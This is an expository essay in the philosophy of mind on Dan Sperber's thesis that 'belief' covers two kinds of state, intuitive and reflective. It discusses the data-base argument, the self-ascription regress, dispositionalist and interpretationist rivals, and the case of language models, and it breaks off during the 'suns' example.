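# Intuitive and Reflective Belief: Whether "Belief" Names Two Kinds of Mental State

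## The question and the terms it needs

On one account, the everyday word "belief" covers two kinds of mental state, intuitive belief and reflective belief. Dan Sperber, a French anthropologist and cognitive scientist, proposed this account and set it out most fully in 1997. It lies between anthropology and the philosophy of mind. For example, a woman looks at a bare tree in autumn and believes that there are leaves under it. She is also a Christian, and she believes that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. If someone asked her whether she believed either of these things, she would sincerely say yes.

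In other respects her two beliefs have little in common. She infers without trying that the tree has shed the leaves, that the path will be slippery, and that she had better find the rake. She draws few conclusions of her own from the Trinity, and she may admit that she does not know exactly what it means for the three to be one. She needs no reason for her belief about the leaves, since she can see them, but she has a reason ready for believing in the Trinity, which is that her church teaches it. The question is whether "believe" names the same mental state in both cases, with only the subject matter changed, or covers two different states.

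Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and reflective beliefs*, argues that "belief" covers two different kinds of mental state, much as "jade" covers two different minerals. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium and nephrite a silicate of calcium and magnesium, but they look alike. On his account, intuitive beliefs are representations that the mind treats as plain fact and uses freely wherever they are relevant. Reflective beliefs are contents that a person holds true because another of her beliefs supports them, such as the belief that a reliable teacher said so.

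Sperber (2010), in *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, describes how intuitive and reflective beliefs differ for the person who holds them. People experience their intuitive beliefs as knowledge of fact, generally without being aware of reasons for them. They hold reflective beliefs for reasons they have in mind, either the authority of the source or a sense that it would be incoherent not to accept the content.

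The jade comparison is inexact because jadeite and nephrite are minerals of equal standing, each with its own formula. For Sperber, intuitive belief is a basic category of the mind's architecture, whereas reflective belief is a loose family of attitudes that shades off into doubt and supposition. Still, just as a buyer who knows only that a stone is jade does not know its chemistry, someone who knows only that the woman believes in the Trinity does not yet know how she will reason with it.

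Sperber's thesis differs from eliminativism, the view that there are no beliefs at all. Eliminativists compare belief to phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off and that turned out not to exist. Sperber thinks that people have many states we can call beliefs, and that these are of different types. Eliminativism is false if people have any beliefs. Sperber's thesis could still be false in that case, because a single kind of state might explain both the beliefs about the leaves and those about the Trinity.

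### Folk psychology and propositional attitudes

*Folk psychology* is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do from what they think and want. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the case of Jay, who wants to avoid Sally and expects her to be at this evening's party. Anyone who knows this will predict that Jay will stay away. The prediction depends on both the desire and the belief, since wanting to avoid Sally gives him no reason to skip a party he does not expect her to attend. It does not depend on *how* he holds the belief. He will stay away whether he saw Sally on her way there or is relying on a friend's word. This is one reason why the single word "belief" works well enough in ordinary life, and why its success there is weak evidence that it names a single kind of mental state.

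Philosophers class belief among the *propositional attitudes*, a term they often credit to Bertrand Russell. "Galileo believes that the earth moves" and "Pia hopes that it will rain" each report such an attitude. The clause after "that" gives a proposition, which is something true or false, and the verb gives the person's attitude to it. Pia might instead fear or doubt that it will rain. A proposition is different from a sentence that expresses it, since Galileo would have stated his belief in Italian, but an English speaker who thinks that the earth moves has the same belief.

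The attitudes fall into two broad groups according to what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is true if it fits the world, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to fit it. The leaves and the Trinity examples both belong to the belief group, so Sperber's question is about a division within that group. The Trinity example also does not fit the definition easily, because if the woman cannot say what it would be for the three to be one, it is unclear which proposition, if any, she has an attitude to.

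### Representation, inference and quotation

A *mental representation* is something in the mind that stands for something else. When a man crosses his kitchen in the dark without hitting the table, he relies on a state of his brain that stands for the table's position, and that state will mislead him if somebody has moved the table. Not every philosopher thinks that beliefs are representations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dispositionalists hold that to believe it is raining is just to have certain dispositions, which on the simplest version are dispositions to observable behaviour. Sperber's thesis is about how a mind inscribes its beliefs, so it presupposes that beliefs are representations. For convenience, he describes mental representations as if they were phrases in an inner language, but he says his argument should also work on other accounts of conceptual capacity,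 including connectionist ones, which model the mind as a network of simple connected units.

An *inference* is a step from one or more representations, its *premises*, to another, its conclusion. In Sperber's everyday example, you hear the doorbell ring and at once believe that someone is at the door. If challenged, you could supply the missing premise, that doorbells ring when people press them, but you did not consciously go through it. Premises need not be beliefs. Someone may suppose, for the sake of argument, that her train is an hour late, and work out that she would miss her connection. She uses the supposition as a premise only within that exercise, whereas a belief that the train was late would also guide what she did next. Sperber identifies intuitive beliefs by their free use as premises, and he places them in a part of the mind he calls the data-base.

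A *metarepresentation* is a representation of another representation. Sperber imagines that Mary has these three beliefs:

- Peter believes that the Earth is flat.
- John said that the Earth is flat.
- The hypothesis that the Earth is flat is absurd.

Mary believes that Peter believes the Earth is flat, that John said the Earth is flat, and that the hypothesis that the Earth is flat is absurd. These beliefs are about a thought, an utterance and an abstract hypothesis. Each contains "the Earth is flat", which Mary does not believe, and the words around it keep it separate from what she takes for fact. She can still reason about it. Her first two beliefs imply that John said something that Peter believes, and her first and third imply that what Peter believes is absurd.

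Mary can even reason from "the Earth is flat" without believing it. To work out what else Peter thinks, she provisionally takes "the Earth is flat" out of "Peter believes that the Earth is flat" and combines it with a premise of her own, that nothing flat is spherical. This gives her "the Earth is not spherical", from which she may conclude only that *Peter believes* that the Earth is not spherical. Sperber's account of reflective belief depends on this ability to use a content without taking it for fact.

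The last pair of terms is *use* and *quotation*. Someone who says that Oxford is old uses the word "Oxford" to talk about a city, while someone who says that "Oxford" has six letters quotes the word to talk about the word itself. Sperber thinks that thought must have something like quotation marks too, because people often have to think about expressions they don't fully understand. Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her head gasket has gone, and she has no idea what a head gasket is. She can still think that her "head gasket", whatever that is, has gone, and conclude that the car needs a repair, but she can only think *about* the concept of a head gasket, not *with* it as the mechanic does.

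When she gets home she may just say, "The head gasket has gone." The mechanic would use the same sentence, and nothing in her voice need show that she is in effect quoting. Sperber notes that expressions in both writing and speech are often logically quotations without being marked as such. Assertions therefore need to be treated with caution as evidence of what a speaker believes, since two people can assert the same sentence with equal sincerity but stand in quite different relations to what it says.

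### Where the idea came from

The worry about "belief" began in anthropology. Anthropologists often write sentences of the form "The So-and-so believe that…", but Sperber complains that few of them have discussed what they mean by the verb. The exception he singles out is Rodney Needham, who concluded in *Belief, Language, and Experience* (1972) that the notion of belief picks out no distinct mode of consciousness and does not merit a place in a universal vocabulary for psychology. *‘Belief’ and Anthropology, in Use and in Theory* compares such complaints with the way anthropologists have actually used "believe" and "belief", finds that the usage does not support them, and concludes that they are probably pseudo-problems. If that is right, the charge that anthropologists are confused about the word fails, but Sperber's claim is largely unaffected, because it is about how minds work. Anthropologists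 could be using the word properly even if it covered two kinds of state.

Sperber's objections to the way his colleagues attributed beliefs go back to *Rethinking Symbolism* (1975), the English translation of a book published in French the year before (Sperber 2007, *Rudiments of Cognitive Rhetoric*). There he argued mainly against the idea that strange-sounding beliefs are coded statements about something else, such as social relations. He dates the distinction between intuitive and reflective beliefs to "Apparently Irrational Beliefs", a 1982 paper in the collection *Rationality and Relativism*, where he called them "factual" and "representational" beliefs. In the same paper he also distinguished contents that the believer understands well enough from contents that she only half understands. He was arguing against relativists, who held that people of different cultures live in different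 worlds, and that a belief that looks irrational from outside may be rational in the believer's world.

"The Epidemiology of Beliefs" followed in 1990. In both papers he argued that a well-designed mind would not treat half-understood ideas as ordinary facts, because it could then fall into contradictions without noticing. In 1997 he still found this argument reasonable but "not quite compelling", since human minds might be badly designed in this respect. He wrote the 1997 paper, published in *Mind & Language*, to answer questions from psychologists and philosophers of mind, and it contains a new argument that he considers stronger. Cambridge University Press reprinted it in 2022 as *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs* in the volume *The Cognitive Science of Belief*.

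### Language models, and the evidence to come

The question now also arises for language models, which are programs that take in text and compute how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow. A model produces a whole answer by adding one such piece and repeating the step. The computation depends on the model's *weights*, a large collection of numbers (billions, in the bigger models). Developers set the weights by training, which adjusts them little by little until the model predicts a huge body of existing text well. The *context* is the text the model is currently given, such as a user's question and the conversation before it. *Activations* are the intermediate values the model computes between context and answer, and they depend on the particular text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the weights again. A fact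 can therefore influence an answer because training left a trace of it in the weights, or because a user typed it into the context, which does not change the weights.

People ask whether such programs have beliefs largely because researchers define deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and scheming in terms of a model's beliefs and intentions, as *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) notes. In a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a majority of a representative US sample also attributed some degree of conscious and folk-psychological experience to ChatGPT, and more frequent users tended to attribute more. This is evidence of how readily people extend the word "belief", but it does not establish what mental states, if any, the programs have.

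Conceptual argument, fieldwork, experiments with people and tests of language models all bear on Sperber's distinction, but they can establish different things. Conceptual argument can show what a mind must be capable of, given certain undisputed abilities. Sperber starts from two such abilities, holding representations as beliefs and representing other representations, and infers that a mind with both can have reflective beliefs. We need observation to find out how many of a person's beliefs are actually reflective.

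Fieldwork supplies cases that experimenters would not think up, and it shows whether people rely on their beliefs in their own lives. But fieldworkers can observe only what people do and say, and have to infer the state of mind behind it. Sperber concedes this difficulty in a comment below his 2010 essay, where he denies that people's assertions and silences reveal the way in which they believe something. Psychologists have more control in experiments, where they can vary one thing at a time and measure how fast, how confidently or how consistently people respond. Their results can show that people treat two sorts of claim differently. It is harder to show that people hold a different kind of attitude to each, since they may just be less sure of one claim or understand it less well.

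Researchers can retrain a language model on a chosen claim and read its activations directly, which they cannot do with people. Such tests can show whether a state of the model functions as a belief, for example whether it makes the model's answers and choices predictable, but they may not settle whether that state should be called a belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* treats belief attribution in purely predictive terms, and grants that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that a language model believes anything.

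## The argument that belief needs a data-base

Sperber's case for two kinds of belief starts from a part of the mind that people share with much simpler animals. An animal that moves about has to adjust its behaviour as its surroundings change. Sperber argues that this requires representations of how things are, which he calls data, and of what to do, which he calls plans. The simplest way to link them is to have a particular datum trigger each plan. When a mouse's senses supply the datum that a cat is approaching, the mouse carries out its plan to flee.

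The data-base is the part of the mouse's mind that holds such data. It counts as a data-base because the mouse acts on anything in it, without further condition, as if it were true. If a child pulls a toy cat across the floor and the mouse mistakes it for a real one, the same datum enters the data-base and the mouse runs just as fast.

A single datum that triggers a single plan hardly requires a store, though. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and, in the northern hemisphere, guide them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), on the philosopher Fred Dretske's view these magnets are a representational system, because their function is to indicate where the water is safe, but the bacteria have no real beliefs, because they lack an integrated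 set of such systems and do not learn by association. The mouse's datum looks more like a belief if it can have several effects, such as making the mouse run now and avoid that corner later. Dretske thought that how rich the system must be before we speak of belief was a matter of terminology. Sperber likewise leaves open whether to use the word for an animal with neither language nor a concept of belief.

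Sperber defines the human data-base as a store whose contents, simply by being in it, serve freely as premises for working out both what to do and what is true. Suppose Mary believes that the library closes at five. She leaves work early to return a book. When she meets a neighbour at six with an armful of library books, she concludes that the neighbour borrowed them before five. She did not learn the closing time for either purpose. "Freely" means only that the belief, unlike a supposition, is not tied to one piece of reasoning. Mary may still forget to use it when it is relevant.

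Sperber calls data-base beliefs *intuitive* because holding them takes no reflection. Mary can believe that the library closes at five without thinking about how she came to believe it or what justifies it. She could believe it even if she were incapable of such thoughts. A belief can be intuitive in this sense without being a hunch, and can be both certain and dull. Sperber adds that if we trust our cognitive mechanisms, the fact that they put something in the data-base is a good reason to treat it as data. This claim about justification depends on that trust, but the definition of the data-base doesn't, because a person with poor eyesight and a bad memory would use false beliefs as data as freely as true ones.

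### The regress

A mouse presumably cannot think that it believes something. People can, and this suggests another idea of what their beliefs might be. Perhaps a person believes something simply because she represents herself as believing it, so that the label makes the belief. Sperber raises this idea in order to reject it, and attributes it to nobody in particular. He writes the label as a prefix, so that Bel(P) means that the thinker believes P. His argument goes like this:

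1. Suppose that Mary believes P because her mind contains Bel(P).
2. Mary can have Bel(P) in mind without believing P. She can doubt that she believes P, wish that she did, or imagine it.
3. So Bel(P) makes P a belief only if Mary takes Bel(P) for fact, which is to say only if she believes Bel(P).
4. By the original supposition, she believes Bel(P) because her mind contains Bel(Bel(P)).
5. She can also have Bel(Bel(P)) in mind without believing it, so the same question returns, and it will return for every further label.
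6. Each label therefore adds only another content for Mary to entertain. What makes a state a belief must be how her mind uses it.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which ordinary cases support. Suppose Mary's husband has come home late for weeks, and P is that he is faithful. She badly wants to believe P. She can imagine the calm evening she would have if she did, and Bel(P) is part of what she imagines, but she does not believe P. Adding more labels, even infinitely many, would not make her believe it. She could imagine a woman who believes P, believes that she believes it, and so on without end, and she would still only be imagining it.

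Some ordinary definitions of belief risk the same regress. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. This works if regarding P as true is a way of treating P. If it meant having the further thought "P is true", the regress would begin, because Mary can entertain that thought without believing it.

### What the regress leaves open

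The regress defeats the view that belief consists in self-ascription, but self-ascription is still evidence of belief. When Mary says "I believe that it's raining", she usually does believe it, just as a note that says "legal tender" usually is legal tender. But a toymaker can print the same words on play money, and a real banknote is money because people accept it in payment. Similarly, saying "I believe that it's raining" is not enough to make it true that the speaker believes it, whether the speaker is a person or a language model.

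Sperber concludes from the regress that the human mind, too, must have a data-base, which he describes as a place in its functional architecture. But the argument doesn't establish that there is a single such place. One part of Mary's brain might hold what she knows about faces, another what she knows about streets, and a third what she knows about prices, and each might feed her decisions directly rather than through a common store. She would still have contents that she used as fact without a further label, so the regress would stop regardless of how many stores she had.

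The regress does require a difference of role. Role is the central idea of *functionalism*, the view that a mental state's type depends on what typically causes it and what it typically causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs with hard drives, which can be plastic or steel so long as they do the right things in a computer. Functionalists usually describe the role of belief roughly as follows. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red. If someone wants a result and believes that an action will bring it about, she will typically form an intention to act, unless she has a stronger contrary desire. This role doesn't require her to think about her beliefs.

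A defender of the labelling view might answer that Sperber is wrong about the label, which is a causal tag with no content for Mary to doubt. A computer, for example, runs files that are marked as programs without having to accept the mark as true. If Bel is a tag of this sort, Mary cannot entertain it in doubt or fantasy, so step 2 fails and there is no regress.

The answer works, but in giving it the defender accepts Sperber's main point, that what makes P a belief is how the mind uses it. The tag marks P as a belief only because Mary's mind treats whatever carries the tag as fact. If her mind instead worked to bring about whatever carried it, the same tag would mark her desires. The tag also need not mean "I believe", so a mouse could have one. The defender has therefore described one way of building a data-base. Her answer does weaken the idea that beliefs are kept in a particular place,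 since tagged items could be anywhere in memory.

A self-ascription can still help cause a belief. A nervous climber may tell herself that she believes the rope will hold, and calm down enough to rely on it. But she believes it will hold because she now relies on it, and she would believe it just as much if she had come to rely on it without telling herself so.

### The belief box

Sperber notes that the philosopher Stephen Schiffer called the data-base the "belief box". The phrase belongs to the language of thought theory, which Jerry Fodor did most to develop and which holds that thinking works with sentences in an inner language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Fodor's general formula for attitudes, which, slightly simplified, is that an organism O has attitude A to the proposition P if and only if O stands in a relation R to some mental representation MP, and MP means that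 P. When Galileo believes that the earth moves, MP is an inner sentence with that meaning, and R is the role that the sentence plays in his mind. If he only hoped that the earth moved, MP could be the same, but R would be different.

In this formula, R determines whether Mary believes P, hopes it or imagines it. The labelling view goes wrong by trying to explain her belief by changing MP, from P to Bel(P). Whatever the new MP is, we still need to know which R she bears to it.

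Neither the formula nor the phrase "belief box" describes R for belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that the phrase is a placeholder for the functional role of belief, and that scientific psychology has to find out exactly what that role is. Saying that a box stops the regress therefore means that something about the role of belief stops it. Sperber partially describes this feature of the role as free use as a premise.

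In *An Argument Against Fodorian Inner Sentence Theories of Belief and Desire*, Pautz complains that philosophers have written a great deal about how an inner sentence gets its meaning but very little about what puts it in the belief box. He considers the suggestion that inner sentences are in the belief and desire boxes if they typically combine to cause the actions that would, according to the belief sentences, satisfy the desires. This condition fits the case of a chimpanzee who pushes a stick into a hole because he wants termites and believes the stick will bring them out.

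Pautz then imagines one of our ancestors, clever but without any public language, in a colour experiment. She gets cheese if she presses a button while two chips look different in colour, and a shock if she presses while they look the same. She sees a red chip and a green one, and presses. On a later trial, a fault in her brain replaces two of her inner sentences. One replacement means that the chips look the *same*, and the other means that pressing while they look the same brings cheese. The two errors cancel out, so she still presses, and Pautz stipulates that her experience and all her behavioural dispositions are unchanged. The inner-sentence theory, combined with the condition he has taken up, implies that she now believes that red and green look the same to her. He finds this plainly false, since she is looking straight at two different colours and acting on the difference.

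Sperber can reply that free use is a more demanding condition. If "the chips look the same" were in her data-base, she would also use it in other tasks, such as sorting ripe fruit from unripe by matching the fruit to the chips, and she would start to make mistakes. By stipulation she makes none, so she is not freely using the faulty sentence as a premise, and it is not an intuitive belief. Pautz argues that stricter theories fail differently, since they imply that someone like her would no longer believe that the chips look different, although nothing she felt or did had changed. This is a serious difficulty for an account of what belief would be in any possible creature. It is less serious for Sperber, because he is describing how human minds in fact work, and nobody has found a brain in which errors cancel out in this way.

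### Patterns instead of a store

Pautz concludes that belief lies nearer the surface than Fodor supposed. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, has defended a view of this kind for two decades. His blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) uses the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. On his view, to have this belief is to be disposed to act and react as such a believer characteristically does, for example to go to the fridge if one wants a beer and to feel surprised if there is none. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, he likens beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert consists in being disposed to do things such as seek company and to enjoy them, although the extravert's brain no doubt explains why she does so.

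The dispositionalist can accept every step of the regress. Saying or thinking "I believe that there is beer in the fridge" is only one of the many dispositions that make up the belief. A man might say it sincerely and then go out to buy beer, walk past the fridge, and show no surprise when a guest reports that it is empty. He would have only a small part of the pattern. The dispositionalist stops the regress with the full pattern and so does not need a data-base. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer Sperber's data-base to Schwitzgebel's dispositions.

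Older versions of dispositionalism faced two problems because they mentioned only outward behaviour. First, believing that it will rain makes someone take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and believes that the umbrella will help, so behaviour alone cannot define the belief. Second, behaviour does not always reveal belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to feel and infer as well as to act, and he does not try to define belief without mentioning other mental states. On his account, the Muscovite's private disapproval is part of what makes it true that he believes the purges are wrong. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that these changes do not save dispositionalism.

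Schwitzgebel also has arguments against stored representations. One, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), concerns which representation causes an action. The woman who looks at the bare tree goes to fetch her rake. She may have acted on "there are leaves under this tree", on "there are wet leaves on the grass", or on "the lawn needs clearing". If belief is a stored representation that causes behaviour, there should be a fact about which of these, or which combination, caused her to fetch the rake. Schwitzgebel thinks the demand for such a fact gives a false picture of the mind.

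A supporter of the data-base can reply that the fact exists but psychologists have not yet found it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's *Against dispositionalism* (2018) holds that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that the general laws by which people acquire, store and change beliefs determine what those relations are. Psychologists would then discover R by studying belief, much as chemists discovered the composition of jade. Schwitzgebel does not rule out their success. In an earlier post, *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), he imagines scientists announcing that they have found the structure one has if one believes that one's daughter is at school, and writes, "That day, I abandon dispositionalism."

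Part of the disagreement is about what a theory of belief should explain. Schwitzgebel imagines two friends who both find plaid dungarees hideous and have all the same dispositions towards them, but whose mental machinery is quite different. If we said that only one of them "believed" that the dungarees were hideous, he argues, we would soon want a word for what the two had in common, and that word would be more useful than "believe". Sperber can agree about the everyday word, but he still needs a good reason to describe the mental machinery in terms of stored representations, and Schwitzgebel doubts that we have one.

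*Interpretationism* also needs no store of beliefs. On Daniel Dennett's version, a person has whatever beliefs best help to predict her behaviour, assuming she is rational. Heddy boards up her windows, telephones several people and buys supplies. A physicist could in principle predict each movement of her arms, but it is far easier to suppose that she believes a hurricane may be coming and wants to be ready. For Dennett, having the belief is just behaving in a way that fits such a pattern. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess-playing machine would therefore have beliefs. Donald Davidson started from the task of understanding someone whose language is wholly unfamiliar. An interpreter could make sense of her words only by working out at the same time what she believed and wanted. For Davidson, a believer is a being who could in principle be interpreted this way.

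For Dennett, Heddy has beliefs because an interpreter could attribute them to her from the pattern in her behaviour. That pattern is there whether or not anyone notices it, so he avoids a regress in which the interpreter's beliefs about Heddy require a second interpreter, and so on. He also avoids Sperber's regress. If Heddy said "I believe that a hurricane is coming" and then went sailing, her words would be one more piece of behaviour to explain, and the best explanation might be that she was joking.

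Interpretationists disagree with Sperber about cases where two sets of attributed beliefs predict a person's behaviour equally well. Dennett and Davidson hold that there may then be no fact about which set she really has. On Sperber's data-base account there is a fact, since one set may be in her data-base and the other not, even if no observer of her behaviour could tell which.

### Beliefs that nobody has stored

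Sperber, like most philosophers who believe in stored representations, admits one exception to the picture of belief as storage. Mary has never represented the fact that there are no kangaroos on Jupiter, but she would agree to it at once if asked. Sperber says that she believes it at least in a dispositional sense, and that for her it follows directly from things she has stored. Such beliefs are called *tacit*, and there is no limit to their number, because someone who has stored the fact that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

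The usual test for a tacit belief is whether the person can derive it quickly from what she has stored. Anyone who remembers how to multiply can work out that 17 times 23 is 391, but few people would say that she believed it before she did the calculation. Because quickness is a matter of degree, there is no sharp boundary between what Mary tacitly believes and what she could merely work out. This need not be a problem for Sperber, since there can still be a definite answer to whether she has stored something.

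What a person has stored also depends on the form of storage. Sperber speaks of inner phrases only for convenience, and some philosophers think that the mind may store something more like maps. A map of the solar system that shows eight planets also shows that there are fewer than nine and fewer than ten. On this view, a person does not need to derive these further beliefs, so far fewer beliefs may be tacit. Moving a mountain on a map likewise changes its distance from every town at once, whereas someone with a list of sentences would have to correct them one by one.

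A chess-playing computer is a harder case. Its programmers gave it many specific strategies, which lead it to try to bring its queen out early in nearly every game. The program doesn't contain the instruction "get the queen out early", or anything from which that instruction could be quickly derived. People may be like this too. A driver might brake, change lanes and choose routes in ways that keep him away from lorries, without ever having thought that lorries were dangerous or stored anything from which he could quickly conclude it. If we say he believes lorries are dangerous, we are relying only on the pattern of his driving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a representationalist who attributes belief whenever such a pattern exists risks becoming a dispositionalist.

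Sperber can avoid this danger by keeping his claim narrow. He holds that everything in Mary's data-base is a belief of hers, but denies that all her beliefs are in it. If the driver's belief about lorries is dispositional, it is another case where the everyday word "belief" covers something other than a data-base belief. But since someone can then believe a thing in the everyday sense without having stored it, Mary's ready agreement to a statement does not show that it is in her data-base.

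### One store or several

A university teacher planning her essay deadlines thinks that term ends on the 12th, so she makes the last essay due on the 10th. That evening, while booking a family holiday, she thinks that term ends on the 5th and buys tickets for the 8th. She reasons from each date and acts on it, so neither is a slip of the tongue, but she has never put the two together. When the airline's confirmation arrives while she is marking, she sees the clash at once. Philosophers call such a mind *fragmented*, meaning that it has different bodies of belief, which guide the person in different settings and may contradict one another.

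Both dates must count as data-base beliefs, since each was as plain a fact to her as the closing time of the library is to Mary. Yet a strict reading of free use excludes them, because each was unavailable for an inference to which it was relevant. There are two ways to resolve this. She may have a single data-base that contains both dates but search it badly, so that the task at hand brings up only one. Or she may have several data-bases, each with free use inside its own setting. Both explanations fit her mistake and her noticing it, since the confirmation could have prompted a better search or let her use beliefs from two data-bases together.

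The regress does not help to choose between them, and neither does the phrase "belief box", which, as Pautz points out, does not commit anyone to a single, undifferentiated store. The form of storage makes some difference, because a list of sentences can contain both "term ends on the 5th" and "term ends on the 12th", but one calendar cannot easily mark the end of the same term on two days. Anyone who thinks that the mind stores maps or calendars therefore probably has to say that the teacher has more than one, and explain how she relates them to each other. Schwitzgebel can say more simply that she has part of the pattern for each belief. Dennett has more difficulty, since he predicts behaviour by assuming that people are rational, though he could say that she believes one date when she is at her desk and the other when she is on the airline's website.

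Fragmentation also makes free use a less reliable mark of intuitive belief. On Sperber's account, the mind uses the contents of intuitive beliefs freely but keeps the contents of reflective beliefs apart, inside other beliefs. Yet the teacher kept two plain matters of fact apart only because they came up in different settings. So if someone draws few conclusions from what she says she believes, she may be holding it inside another belief, or she may have stored it as fact in a fragment that she seldom uses. Watching her in the setting where the belief comes up would help to tell which. The teacher at her desk used the 12th without thinking about where she had got it, whereas the woman who believes in the Trinity can say, even in church, that she believes it because the church teaches it.

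## The argument for a second, reflective kind of belief

The woman who can say, even in church, why she believes in the Trinity has kept the doctrine together with its source. Sperber takes this as a clue to how she stores it. On his account, her data-base contains the doctrine only as part of a longer belief, roughly that the church is reliable and teaches that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one.

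It is easiest to see how this could work when the person rejects the embedded claim. Mary's data-base contains the belief that Peter believes that the Earth is flat. In a sense, it therefore also contains "the Earth is flat", but she does not use that claim to plan journeys. Sperber says that the words around the claim *insulate* it from everything else she has stored. She can still reason with it in a temporary workspace, for example to work out that Peter must think the Earth is not spherical. She stores this conclusion only under "Peter believes that", so it becomes a belief about Peter rather than a false belief about the Earth. That belief is probably true, although Peter may never have drawn the conclusion himself.

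Sperber's account keeps such contents apart without giving the mind a separate box for each attitude, such as supposing, guessing or imagining. He finds a separate box for desires quite plausible, but boxes for guesses or suppositions much less so. Someone who stores "It is doubtful that the devil exists" as a plain belief thereby doubts that the devil exists, and someone who stores "The claim that the Earth is flat has been refuted" thereby disbelieves that it is flat. Sperber calls these *reflective attitudes*. A mind that has a data-base and can represent representations can have any number of them, and they range gradually from conviction to disbelief.

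### When the surrounding belief vouches for the content

Now suppose that Mary stores "Everybody knows that real truffles are expensive". She will say that truffles are expensive if asked, and agree if someone else says it, so in the everyday sense she believes it. But in her mind "real truffles are expensive" is still part of a longer belief, as "the Earth is flat" was. The difference is that this longer belief implies that the part it contains is true.

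Sperber calls the surrounding part of such a belief a *validating context* and writes the whole as V(R), where R is the embedded content. If D is the data-base, his two kinds of belief are as follows:

- Mary believes R **intuitively** if R is in D.
- Mary believes R **reflectively** if V(R) is in D and V is, for her, a validating context.

V(R) can support R without guaranteeing it. Reliable teachers are sometimes wrong, but "the teacher, who is reliable, said that R" is still a validating context. Sperber's other examples include "I remember that, the day we first met, it was raining", "There are indubitable signs that someone has been searching the house" and the belief that scientists have shown a daily glass of wine to be good for the heart. These contexts share little beyond giving the thinker a reason to accept R, which is why he regards reflective belief as a loose family.

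A reflective belief differs from a tacit one because the believer has represented what she believes. Mary has represented the price of truffles, though only as part of something longer. She has never represented the absence of kangaroos on Jupiter. The definitions allow R to be in D on its own as well, so that she believes it in both ways.

The argument so far needs only the two abilities Sperber starts from, belief and metarepresentation. People who have both can have beliefs about representations, and some of those beliefs will imply that the representation is true. Sperber admits in a footnote that one could block the inference by assuming that beliefs are never about representations, but Mary's belief about what John said is a counterexample. So V(R) can certainly be in D, but it is less clear whether R ever stays inside V(R).

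### The last train to Oxford

You ask a railway employee when the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves, and he says "At 11:45". Sperber thinks you will probably form a data-base belief that the employee, who is reliable on such matters, said the train leaves at 11:45. By definition, you then reflectively believe that the train leaves at 11:45.

One objection is that if you trust the man, you would take out the time of the train and store it as a fact about trains, which you may remember long after you have forgotten him. The embedded version would then be only a step on the way to an ordinary belief. Sperber uses the term *disquotational incontinence* for the general idea that whenever a content occurs in a validating context, the mind automatically takes it out and adds it to the data-base.

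He agrees that this often happens, and that it has quite likely happened with the train. But an opponent who wants to do without reflective beliefs altogether has to make two claims:

- **Storage:** whenever V(R) is in D, R is in D as well.
- **Behaviour:** whenever both are in D, anything you do or say that expresses your belief in R comes from the separate copy of R, and never from V(R).

The claim about behaviour is necessary because a separate copy could be stored without doing anything. Sperber argues against the claim by imagining that you walk back from the information desk and your companion asks when the last train is. You say, "It is at 11:45." Sperber thinks you are both reporting what the employee told you and, by repeating it without reservation, endorsing it. You speak on the employee's authority, so your answer expresses the reflective belief. Months later, when you have forgotten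 the employee, the same words could only express the intuitive one.

This is a plausible description, but the example does not establish it, because you would have said the same thing if you had drawn on the separate copy. The opponent's claim about behaviour is also an assumption, since nothing in the conversation supports it.

### Three replies to the objection

Sperber begins his defence of the storage claim by arguing that the burden of proof falls on those who deny reflective belief, even though he is the one proposing a new kind of mental state. Everyone already accepts, he says, that the mind has data-bases and can represent representations, and these give rise to a range of reflective attitudes. Most of these attitudes do not justify extracting the content and storing it as fact, as when someone doubts that the devil exists or grants it for the sake of argument. Anyone who denies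 that reflective belief exists must therefore add a mechanism that finds every validated content among these attitudes and extracts it.

But the opponent has a good answer, because the mechanism may just be ordinary inference. To understand that V is validating is to see that R follows. Sperber strengthens this answer by granting that if you have an intuitive belief P and are disposed to infer Q from it spontaneously, it is reasonable to say that you intuitively believe Q. The opponent therefore need not show that anyone stores a second copy, only that people are ready to infer it. So the reply from burden of proof gives Sperber little support, and whether people automatically accept what they are told is partly a matter for experiment.

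Sperber's older reply was that extraction would be dangerous when the content is half understood. Suppose a believer takes "the Father and the Son are one" out of its context and reads it as a plain statement of identity. He also believes that the Son died on the cross, so he can infer that the Father died on the cross, which his church denies. He may act on one belief one day and on its opposite another day without noticing. This reply works only if human minds are well designed, so in 1997 Sperber looked for an argument that did not depend on that assumption.

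The new argument is that sometimes people *cannot* take the content out, because they lack the concepts to store it on its own. A girl called Lisa hears her science teacher say that there are millions of suns in the universe. Lisa has always understood "Sun" as the name of one particular thing, and does not know what it could mean to speak of "a sun". She guesses that suns must be like the Sun, and also that the teacher means something more exact. Sperber attributes three intuitive beliefs to her:

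- The teacher, who is reliable on such matters, said that there are millions of "suns" in the universe.
- There are millions of Sun-like things in the universe.
- There are millions of "suns", whatever the teacher means by "sun", in the universe.

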